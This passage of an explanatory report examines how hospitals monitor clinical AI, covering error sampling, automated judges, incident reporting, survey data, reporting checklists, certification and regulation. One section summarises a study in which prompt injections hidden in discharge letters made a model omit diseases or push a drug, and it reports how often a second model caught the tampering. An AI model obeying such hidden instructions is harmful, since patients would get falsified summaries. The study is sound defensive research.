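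That person also needs a fallback, such as the previous version of the system. If the vendor has retired that version, the social workers would have to go back to reading charts, so the hospital should keep enough staff who know how to do that.

### Why 50 reviews a month are too few

Hospitals usually can't check every output, so they review a sample. Suppose 2% of drafted discharge summaries contain a serious error, and a doctor checks 50 summaries a month against the record. She should find one error a month on average, or two if the error rate doubles to 4%.

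She can't tell much from finding two errors in a month instead of one. Even at the old rate, she would find two or more in about 26% of months, and at the new rate she would find none in about 13%.

With fifty reviews a month, the hospital could set an alarm at four errors, which would go off by chance in only about 2% of months. The alarm would catch a jump to a 10% error rate in about 75% of months, but it would catch the doubling in only about 14%.

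To plan a better sample, the hospital has to choose two risks. One is the chance of a false alarm, here 5%, in a test that looks only for a rise (a one-sided test). The other is the chance of missing a real rise, here 20%, which gives the test 80% power. The number of reviews needed is roughly

n = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.04 × 0.96)) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)]² ≈ 390

The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% and 80%. Among 390 summaries, the doctor should find about 8 errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one, a gap much less likely to arise by chance.

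At 50 reviews a month, a hospital needs almost eight months to reach 390. If it produces 1,000 summaries a month, the higher error rate will have led to more than 150 extra serious errors by then. Doing all 390 reviews in one month at five minutes each would take about 33 hours.

The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the doctor catches every error. If she catches half, she sees rates of 1% and 2% and needs about 790 reviews. Detecting a smaller rise, from 2% to 3%, takes about 1,400 reviews even if she catches every error.

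Each group of patients also needs its own sample. If 10% of patients need an interpreter, a random sample would have to include about 3,900 summaries to contain 390 of theirs. Sampling that group separately requires far fewer summaries. For the housing model, the sample must again include patients without a flag.

### Cheaper warning signs

Some checks need very few reviewers. The hospital can keep 500 old notes with agreed labels and run the housing model on them every week. Because the notes never change, a shift in the answers suggests that the software has changed, even if the vendor didn't announce it. A language model may give slightly different answers to the same note each time, so the hospital should first measure how much they normally vary. This check can't detect a new template or a new group of patients, because neither appears in the old notes.

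Counting flags covers part of that gap. If the model normally flags 200 of 1,000 patients a week, the count will usually vary between about 175 and 225 by chance alone. A drop to 140 is worth a phone call that day. Fewer patients may have housing problems, or a software update may have stopped the social workers' notes from reaching the model. Staff can also watch the length of notes, the share of patients with no notes and how often social workers reject a flag.

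Counts of flagged patients are quick to collect, but they don't show whether the model is flagging the right patients. It could flag 200 patients every week while the share of them who need help falls by half.

### Can one language model monitor another?

A language model can read far more outputs than people can. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, a September 2026 paper, draws on 350,000 conversations with an AI coach that people used between therapy sessions. Reading them all at two minutes each would take a person nearly 11,700 hours. The paper argues that occasional checks by clinicians are likely to miss important failures, while checking every message is impractical and tires reviewers, who then make mistakes. It recommends combining automated and human evaluation, and using what the reviewers find to improve both the AI and the automated checks.

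An automated judge can help a hospital detect errors in a deployed system even if it is often wrong. Suppose a hospital produces 10,000 summaries a month, 2% of which contain a serious error. The judge flags 80% of the bad summaries and 5% of the good ones.

| | Summaries with a serious error | Correct flags | False flags | Total flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal month | 200 | 160 | 490 | 650 | 25% |
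| Errors double | 400 | 320 | 480 | 800 | 40% |
| Judge wrongly flags 6.5% instead of 5% | 200 | 160 | 637 | 797 | 20% |

Three-quarters of the flags in a normal month are wrong, so the hospital couldn't use the judge to decide which summaries are safe. But a rise from 650 flags to 800 is far too large to be due to chance, and the hospital would notice it within a month.

The last row shows that the judge can drift too, perhaps because the same new template confuses it, and the total then looks almost the same as if errors had doubled. Reviewers can tell which has happened by checking a sample of the flags. In 100 flags, they should find about 40 real errors if the summaries have got worse and about 20 if the judge has. This is much less work than 390 reviews, but it won't reveal a new kind of error that the judge never flags, so reviewers should also check some unflagged summaries. All of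 these numbers are invented, and a hospital would first have to measure its own judge's error rates.

Another approach is to examine the model's internal calculations. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) used software to translate these calculations into plain language, which they call the model's verbalised thoughts. A second language model then checked either this text or the model's answer for signs of tampering.

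The tampering was a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in a document or image that the model reads. One hidden instruction made the model leave diseases out of its summary of a discharge letter. The second model spotted this in 49 of 50 cases from the verbalised thoughts, but in only 2 of 50 from the summaries. Two physicians who read a sample of the answers also flagged almost none in this task. The detection rate from the thoughts is impressive because a busy reviewer would approve a fluent summary with a disease missing.

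Other attacks were harder to detect. When a different kind of hidden instruction made the model recommend a particular drug, the method caught 7 of 50 cases. In the same test with a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, it flagged tampered and untouched letters equally often. Hauke and colleagues also cite a warning that the translation may reflect information already in the translating software rather than what is happening in the model.

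The work is promising for security, but it tested deliberate tampering, and a model that misreads "RA" may not leave a similar trace. The method also needs access to the model's internal workings, which a hospital has if it runs an open model but generally not if it sends notes to a vendor's model.

### Waiting for people to report problems

Most systems have a button for reporting a bad answer, but people use it less as the system becomes routine. At Yuksel's hospital, 28 physicians had 482 conversations with the assistant in a one-month pilot. After the launch, 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations over five months. Feedback fell compared with the pilot, even though monthly use had risen about sixfold. Yuksel concludes that the hospital needs automated monitoring as well as user feedback.

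This may be partly because the pilot's physicians had joined a test and expected to give feedback. They also used the assistant more. Each had about 17 conversations in a month, while the average later user had about three. Whatever the reason, a hospital shouldn't take fewer complaints as a sign of fewer errors.

Incident reports cover more serious problems, and organisations can pool them. In August 2026 ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, extended its Problem Reporting Network to errors, malfunctions and near misses that involve AI (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*). ECRI had surveyed 124 hospital leaders responsible for quality, safety, risk and compliance. Over the previous year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, and 9% said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.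 Another 35% were unsure, although Pennic gives two versions of what they were unsure about.

Those percentages are shares of leaders, not of outputs, so they don't give an error rate. The survey is still decent evidence that errors are reaching patients. The leaders' uncertainty is also informative, because it is their job to know whether this is happening.

Pooling reports helps most with rare faults. If a scribe records a relative's illness as the patient's once in 20,000 notes, a small hospital may see the error once and assume it was bad luck. A network that receives the same report from 30 hospitals can recognise a fault in the product and warn the others.

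Reports can't show how often a fault occurs, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported. If reports double, the software may have become worse, or a training session may have reminded staff to use the form. People also report only what they notice, so the housing model's false alarms are more likely to be reported than the patients it misses.

### How many hospitals check?

The best figures come from the American Hospital Association's surveys of US hospitals. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* summarises Nong and colleagues' (2025) analysis of the 2023 survey. Among hospitals with predictive models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias. Testing was more common at hospitals that built their own models, had higher operating margins or belonged to a larger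 system.

ONC's analysis of the 2024 survey shows some improvement. Among hospitals that use predictive AI, the table gives the share that did each check for most or all of their models.

| Check | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | Not asked | 58% |

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports lower figures from the same 2024 survey: 65.6% for accuracy, 52.9% for bias and 53.3% for monitoring after launch. Its figures seem to cover a wider group of hospitals, including some whose models weren't connected to the record system. Almost a third of the hospitals (32.6%) did none of the three for most of their models, and 28.2% of those hospitals already used generative AI.

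These answers probably overstate how well hospitals monitor their models. Only about half of those invited responded, and the respondent was typically the chief information officer, who may have helped choose the software. A hospital could also truthfully say it monitors a model if somebody reviews 50 outputs once a year. This may be why *Rethinking AI in Medical Imaging* (2026) can claim, without giving data, that most health systems lack the infrastructure to notice when an AI tool gets worse.

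Local checks can reveal problems that a vendor's accuracy figures would not. At the University of California, San Francisco, clinicians examined a tool that used details such as ethnicity and financial class to predict who would miss an appointment. The software double-booked those patients' slots, so if both patients in a slot turned up, each got less time. The health system chose instead to help patients who were likely to miss appointments, with flexible appointments, transport and childcare.

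The survey questions on testing covered predictive AI, so they provide little information about whether hospitals check generative AI, the software that writes text. The share of hospitals using generative AI connected to their record system nearly doubled in a year, from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. Richwine and colleagues report that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025 and call this more than double the 2024 rate, but the 77% also includes tools not connected to the record system, which the 2024 figure left out. Their study has no figures on local testing.

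### What the research on monitoring has found

*Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) described the evidence on particular monitoring methods as sparse and varied. Two reviews from 2026 suggest this hasn't changed much.

*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, May 2026) examined 25 earlier reviews. The reviews consistently recommended monitoring, but they agreed little on which methods to use, when to act, how to check fairness or what to do about a problem. As with the guidelines, some of the agreement that monitoring is necessary may not be independent, since the reviews can draw on the same papers.

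Their second review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, July 2026), looked for the studies themselves and found 18 studies or reports on what happens to clinical AI after development. Only some monitored a system in live use. Others ran silent trials, tested monitoring methods, looked for weaknesses before launch or examined how hospitals govern AI. The direct evidence was limited, came mostly from high-income settings and leaned towards radiology. Methods that work in radiology may not transfer to patient notes, because a radiology department can often compare a model's output with a specialist's report on the same scan, whereas a hospital may never learn whether a patient its model didn't flag was homeless.

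The review probably understates how much monitoring goes on. It included only peer-reviewed work in English and didn't systematically search preprints, vendors' documents or hospitals' own reports, where hospitals would be likely to describe routine checks. However, hospitals with strong evidence that their monitoring works would have good reason to publish it.

In November, Yesil (2026) reported in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* that a review of 12 studies found none that described a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the AI after launch. The short article doesn't name the review, so readers can't check how the studies were chosen or what counted as formal. The headline also overstates the finding, which shows only that the studies didn't report such a mechanism. A paper about building and launching a system may not mention what happened later.

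### Has monitoring prevented harm?

None of the studies, reviews or surveys above shows that a monitoring programme prevented harm to patients. El Arab and colleagues say the findings of their July review should not be treated as validated standards for oversight. The closest thing to a success is the silent trial of the kidney-imaging model, in which the team found and repaired a failure, but this was before anyone relied on the model.

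The case for monitoring therefore rests on evidence that deployed systems sometimes perform badly without their users realising. In their May review, El Arab and colleagues cite an independent test of a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of medical records software. The model missed many cases and could have overwhelmed staff with alerts, although hospitals had already adopted it widely. Monitoring can find faults like these, but it is much less certain whether hospitals find them early enough and then act.

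Researchers could test whether monitoring helps by having hospitals in one network start the same monitoring programme at different times, in random order, and comparing how long faults last and how many patients they affect. Serious harm is rare, so such a study might need many hospitals to detect a change in it, but the time taken to notice and correct a fault would be easier to measure.

One hospital can run a smaller test on its own. It could take a copy of last month's notes, delete everything the social workers wrote, run the housing model on the rest and add the results, unannounced, to the monitoring team's weekly figures. Nobody treating patients should see these results. The hospital could then count the days until someone asks why the number of flags has dropped.

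## Do checklists, certificates and laws change what developers and hospitals do?

A guideline can recommend local testing, but a busy team may skip it unless somebody asks to see the results. Journals and conferences try to prevent this with checklists, accrediting bodies with certificates, and governments with laws. The best evidence is about checklists, because researchers can count completed forms and published papers.

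### Mentioning a problem is not the same as handling it

Most researchers in health NLP know that their systems can be biased or useless in practice. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, 2026) reviewed 201 studies from 2019 to 2024 that used language models to detect conditions such as depression from text. It divided the work into five stages, from choosing the problem to deployment, and recorded where each paper mentioned bias or clinical usefulness.

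81.6% of the papers mentioned one of these topics at some stage, 20.4% did so for at least three stages, and 2.5% (five papers) did so for all five stages. Data collection came up most often, in 53.2% of papers, and what happens after deployment came up least often, in 15.4%. None of the papers described rigorous validation in a realistic clinical setting, and Bleuze knew of no paper whose system was in routine use.

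Even the 81.6% is a weak sign that researchers deal with these problems, because the review counted a sentence regardless of the point it made. A paper counted the same whether its researchers had reduced bias or only said their results might be biased. The most common theme, in 60 papers, was class imbalance, where one label is much rarer than another. Researchers typically corrected it to protect their model's score, and the correction may not make the model any fairer between patients.

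The papers mentioned problems more often than they acted on them. In 52 of the 201 papers, the researchers acknowledged that the people in their data might not represent the people the system was for. Yet only 43 papers reported any demographic information about participants, and 11 reported race, ethnicity or cultural background. Five mentioned fairness between groups, and only some of those gave results by group. A paper on the housing model could likewise admit in one sentence that its notes leave out people who never get past the emergency department. Collecting those people's notes would take months, but either would count as one mention.

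The measure can also underrate careful teams, because a short conference paper has little room to describe everything they did. One person extracted the information from all 201 papers, so some errors are likely. But the review found no clinical trials, and a team would be unlikely to leave one out of its paper.

Studies with at least one medically affiliated author covered a wider range of conditions and used better sources, such as clinical interviews and health records. This may be because those authors knew what clinicians need, or only because they had access to the records.

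### What researchers write when a form asks them

A checklist makes researchers answer questions they might otherwise avoid. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) checklist has 23 questions, each answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable". Five are general, such as whether the study used human annotators or participants, and the other 18 ask for details. Researchers who answer "yes" to a detailed question point to a section of their paper, and those who answer "no" have to explain why.

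In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed 73,922 checklist answers from 3,214 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a large NLP conference. The papers cover NLP in general, so many have nothing to do with health.

Jinnath and Zhao judged 44.9% of the explanations for "no" answers in the main track to be poor or in bad faith, but they measured only length and failed any explanation of ten words or fewer. That rule would fail one of their own example explanations, "The artifacts are used with their original license", which has eight words. The 213 explanations that authors left blank, about a tenth of the total, are better evidence of carelessness.

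Some authors gave contradictory answers on their checklists. They might say, for example, that they had used no human participants or annotators, and then that an ethics board had approved their data collection. The paper's abstract reports contradictions in 6% of checklists, but the detailed results give 15.5% for the main track and 18.1% for the Findings track, which takes papers with narrower contributions. Jinnath and Zhao don't explain the difference. They suggest switching off the detailed questions when an author answers "no" to the general one, which would prevent these contradictions but wouldn't make anyone think harder about ethics.

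The answers about risk are more worrying. According to Jinnath and Zhao, 53% of main-track authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. The answer seems to have been a plain "no" for only 223 of these roughly 960 papers, and was presumably "not applicable" for most of the rest. "Not applicable" would be very hard to defend for a model that reads medical notes, though it may be fair for a paper about parsing grammar.

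Authors also have a reason to tick "yes". Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier study of 10,405 submissions, in which papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often. This may be because careful researchers write better papers, but authors who notice the pattern can still tick "yes" in the hope of being accepted. Jinnath and Zhao did not check whether the "yes" answers were true, and they had no similar conference without a checklist for comparison, so their analysis shows how people fill in the form but does not establish whether the form changes their research.

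### Reporting guidelines, before and after

Reporting guidelines list what a paper should disclose. TRIPOD-LLM, published in July 2024, extends an older guideline for prediction models to language models. It adds items for problems such as contamination and answers that vary between attempts.

The Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART) covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. According to *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, researchers following CHART should identify the exact model, explain how they developed their prompts and asked the questions, state the reference standard, archive the answers, and report any that are potentially harmful.

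Some researchers do adjust their methods to fit a checklist. *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models* tested answers to Chinese patients' questions about lost vision, and its team followed the CHART reporting checklist by recording model identifiers, access routes and testing dates during the study. But a badly designed study can follow a reporting guideline perfectly. *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, a study of advice on mouth ulcers, used CHART and states that completing the checklist did not validate its methods.

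*Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reporting improved after TRIPOD-LLM by comparing 124 radiology studies published before it with 122 published in the following five months.

| Detail reported | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version of the model | 26.6% | 28.7% |
| Date the researchers used it | 37.1% | 34.4% |
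| Full prompts | 51.6% | 30.3% |
| Number of attempts at each question | 27.4% | 18.0% |

None of the details checked improved significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Significantly fewer of the later studies gave their full prompts, although more gave partial examples. Five months is too short for a fair test, because researchers had probably written many of the later papers before the guideline appeared. Still, a hospital that wanted to copy one of these studies would usually not know which version of the model to use.

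*Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies of kidney care and found similar gaps. The studies generally explained their background and aims well but often left out details of their data and prompts. Few discussed fairness or how a hospital would use the model.

Older guidelines have had more time to change practice. *TRIPOD statement*, a before-and-after study of the original TRIPOD, compared 70 articles on prediction models in seven leading medical journals. The articles reported 74% of the recommended items before the guideline and 76% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reporting was no better in articles that cited TRIPOD. The quality of the methods did improve over the same period.

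Adherence to the TRIPOD reporting checklist varies a lot between fields. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* found that studies of conventional models reported 38% of TRIPOD's items on average, while machine-learning studies reported 28% of the items in TRIPOD+AI, a newer version. Researchers wrote many of those papers in a hurry during the pandemic. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, a review of 28 studies in cancer care, found an average of 60% for TRIPOD+AI, and *Machine Learning–Based Prognostic Models for Functional Outcomes in Spinal Cord Injury* found a median of 74.2% for TRIPOD across 19 studies.

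An average also gives every item equal weight, though some take far more work than others. All 28 studies in the cancer review defined the outcome they were predicting and stated their limitations, but only seven covered class imbalance. A paper can therefore get a respectable score while omitting what a hospital most needs to know.

The most encouraging figures come from clinical trials. *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* (Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to score 21,041 trial reports against CONSORT, the main guideline for reporting randomised trials, first published in 1996. Average adherence was 27% before 1990, 34% in the 1990s and 57% after 2010. Journals and research practice changed in many other ways over those decades, so the increase can't all be attributed to CONSORT. Some important details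 are still rarely reported. Across the whole period, only 16% of the reports described how researchers stopped staff from knowing which group the next patient would join.

### A checklist that nobody checks

The strongest test of a checklist comes from animal research. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, one group of authors had to complete a checklist from ARRIVE, a guideline for reporting animal experiments, when they submitted a paper, and a control group did not. No paper in either group came close to full compliance, and median compliance was less than 40%. Of 38 items, only the reporting of how the animals were kept clearly improved. The paper concludes that making a checklist "mandatory" without checking compliance has little or no effect.

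*A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* found a much larger effect. Reporting of sample-size calculations, randomisation and blinding improved by at least 65% in journals that required a checklist, compared with at most 25% in journals that didn't. This study did not assign checklists at random, so other differences between the journals may explain part of the gap. For example, some editors may have returned papers with missing answers.

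Animal studies differ greatly from research on clinical notes, but authors in both fields can quickly tick a box on a checklist. A hospital buying a housing model should therefore ask the vendor for test results by patient group, rather than whether it tested for bias, and have someone at the hospital read them.

### Certificates for hospitals

Hospitals have their own version of the checklist. In June 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians. The partners aimed to reach over 80% of US healthcare organisations (Joint Commission, 2025). CHAI announced their first joint guidance on September 17 (CHAI, 2025).

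The Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* has seven elements:

- policies and a governance structure;
- patient privacy and transparency;
- data security and limits on how others may use the data;
- monitoring of quality;
- voluntary, blinded reporting of safety events, which hides the hospital's identity;
- assessment of risk and bias;
- education and training.

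Some of the advice is specific. Before buying a tool, a hospital should ask how the vendor tested it and whether the vendor will validate it on a sample of patients like the hospital's own. Contracts should ban re-identification and give the hospital the right to audit the vendor. Tools that influence clinical decisions should get more frequent staff checks than tools that help with paperwork.

Other parts of the guidance leave the difficult decision to the hospital. They say that patients should be told that AI directly affects their care "when appropriate", and that consent should be obtained "where and when relevant". *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary, points out that the hard part is deciding what counts as "appropriate" and "relevant". Doctors don't ask permission for each scalpel, and it isn't obvious whether every radiology report that involved AI needs a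 disclaimer. Under this wording, a hospital could tell every patient about the housing model or tell nobody, and in either case say that it had followed the guidance.

CHAI turned the guidance into more detailed playbooks with help from more than 100 healthcare organisations. The playbooks cover eight areas, including risk assessment, data management and dealing with outside suppliers (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). In June 2026, about a week after CHAI released them, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary AI certification. Organisations can apply even if the Joint Commission doesn't accredit them (Fierce Healthcare, *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*). Olsen (2026) reports in *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* that the certification's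 designers want it to work for small rural clinics as well as major health systems.

The certificate covers an organisation's governance, not its AI products. A certified hospital could have a capable committee, a careful contract and well-trained staff, and still use a model that finds only 60% of patients with housing needs. The guidance behind the scheme calls for hospitals to test and monitor their tools but sets no minimum accuracy. A single minimum would be hard to choose because flagging a housing need and warning about a drug dose require very different standards.

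Hackensack Meridian Health, New Jersey's largest health network, announced on July 29, 2026 that it was the first to earn the certificate (Hackensack Meridian Health, 2026; Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*). According to Joel Klein, the network's digital chief, the assessor picked an AI tool from the network's inventory and asked for everything connected with it, including the vendor's contract, the evaluation data and the risk assessment. The assessor also asked staff how they used the tool, and whether they followed it without question or didn't know it existed (Digital Health Insights, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification*).

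This is a much better check than a form, because a hospital can write a policy in an afternoon but can't easily invent two years of test results or coach every nurse. But the result depends heavily on which tool the assessor picks, and the account comes from an executive whose organisation passed.

The first certificate also can't show that the scheme changes anything. Hackensack Meridian earned it within about two months of the launch, and Klein says the network already had a long-standing culture of AI governance. The scheme seems to have recognised work the network had already done. A better test would count the AI tools a hospital had tested on its own patients before it applied, and count again a year after it was certified.

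Certifiers may also start to compete for applicants. *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations* (Pennic, 2026) reports that URAC, another US accrediting body, awarded its first health AI accreditations to three organisations in August. Competition could improve the schemes, or applicants could choose the easiest one.

### What the law requires now

A US developer's legal duties depend mainly on what the software is for. Software that diagnoses disease or recommends treatment can count as a medical device, and its maker may then need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes administrative software from the device category. It also excludes some tools that advise clinicians, provided the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. A scribe that only drafts notes will usually fall outside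 the device rules. The housing model probably would too, because it suggests whom a social worker should visit and doesn't diagnose or treat anyone.

The FDA is still considering how to regulate devices that generate text. On October 19, 2026, the American Hospital Association sent the agency its recommendations on "potential regulatory frameworks" for them (AHA News, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026). Until the FDA adopts new rules, the existing device rules apply to these products too. Authorisation does not prove that patients benefit, because clinical effectiveness is rarely evaluated.

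Since January 2025, a separate US rule has required developers of record systems certified under a federal programme to show users certain facts about the predictive tools they supply, such as the intended use, the training data and any tests of validity and fairness. The rule doesn't require the tools to be accurate, and it places no duty on a hospital that builds its own housing model. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing the requirement, so a hospital should confirm that it still applies before relying on it. HIPAA's privacy rules bind the hospital whether or not the requirement is removed.

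The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper, setting duties for "high-risk" systems that include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Health software can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated medical device or because the Act lists its use, such as triaging emergency patients. Whether the housing model would count is debatable, since it helps decide who gets a visit but not who is eligible for a service.

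These high-risk duties don't bind anyone yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028, for regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). European rules on medical devices and personal data already apply to health software.

### Should the standards be binding?

The best argument for binding rules is that voluntary schemes tend to attract organisations that are already doing well. The US hospitals that don't test or monitor most of their predictive models have the least reason to volunteer for assessment. Patients can't make up for this by choosing a better hospital, because they can't compare AI policies in an emergency.

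Binding rules can also help hospitals get information they can't get on their own. The Joint Commission and CHAI tell hospitals to ask vendors about known risks and biases, but a rural hospital with one small contract can't make a large vendor answer. A disclosure law would give it the same right to that information as a hospital network with a team of lawyers.

The Joint Commission and CHAI favour voluntary safety reporting. They argue that it avoids a regulatory burden that could hold back innovation, and that blinded reports let hospitals learn from one another without being identified. The second argument is stronger, because staff may well admit a mistake more readily if it won't lead to a fine. The guidance gives no figures for the burden, and both organisations run voluntary programmes, so they have an interest in keeping reporting voluntary.

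Voluntary standards are also quicker to write and easier to correct. The Joint Commission and CHAI went from their first guidance to a working certificate in about nine months. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for high-risk systems will start more than three years later at the earliest. A law that is slow to change is especially harmful if it requires an untested safeguard, such as an explanation with every housing flag.

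Voluntary guidance can become more like a legal requirement. According to the National Law Review, the Joint Commission's guidance is likely to influence future accreditation. Hospitals have much stronger reasons to seek accreditation than an optional certificate.

The research so far doesn't settle whether compulsory rules work better than voluntary ones. Srinivasan and colleagues found that FDA-regulated trials reported slightly fewer CONSORT items than other trials (61% against 67%), but the difference was too small to matter much, and the FDA doesn't rely on published articles alone. The animal-research trial is more useful because its checklist was compulsory and still changed almost nothing. A voluntary scheme might well achieve more than an unenforced law if its assessors read contracts and question nurses.

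That favours making a duty binding when an outsider can easily verify it and its value isn't in much doubt. A binding rule could require vendors to tell hospitals before replacing a model and to publish the model's error rates by patient group. Methods that researchers still disagree about, such as those for explaining a flag, fit better in guidelines that their writers can revise.

The EU's delay gives researchers a chance to measure a law's effects. They could ask European hospitals now how many of their AI tools they have tested on their own patients, then ask again after December 2027, using hospitals elsewhere as a comparison. They would also need to see the test results, since a hospital facing a new law has an incentive to overstate its testing.
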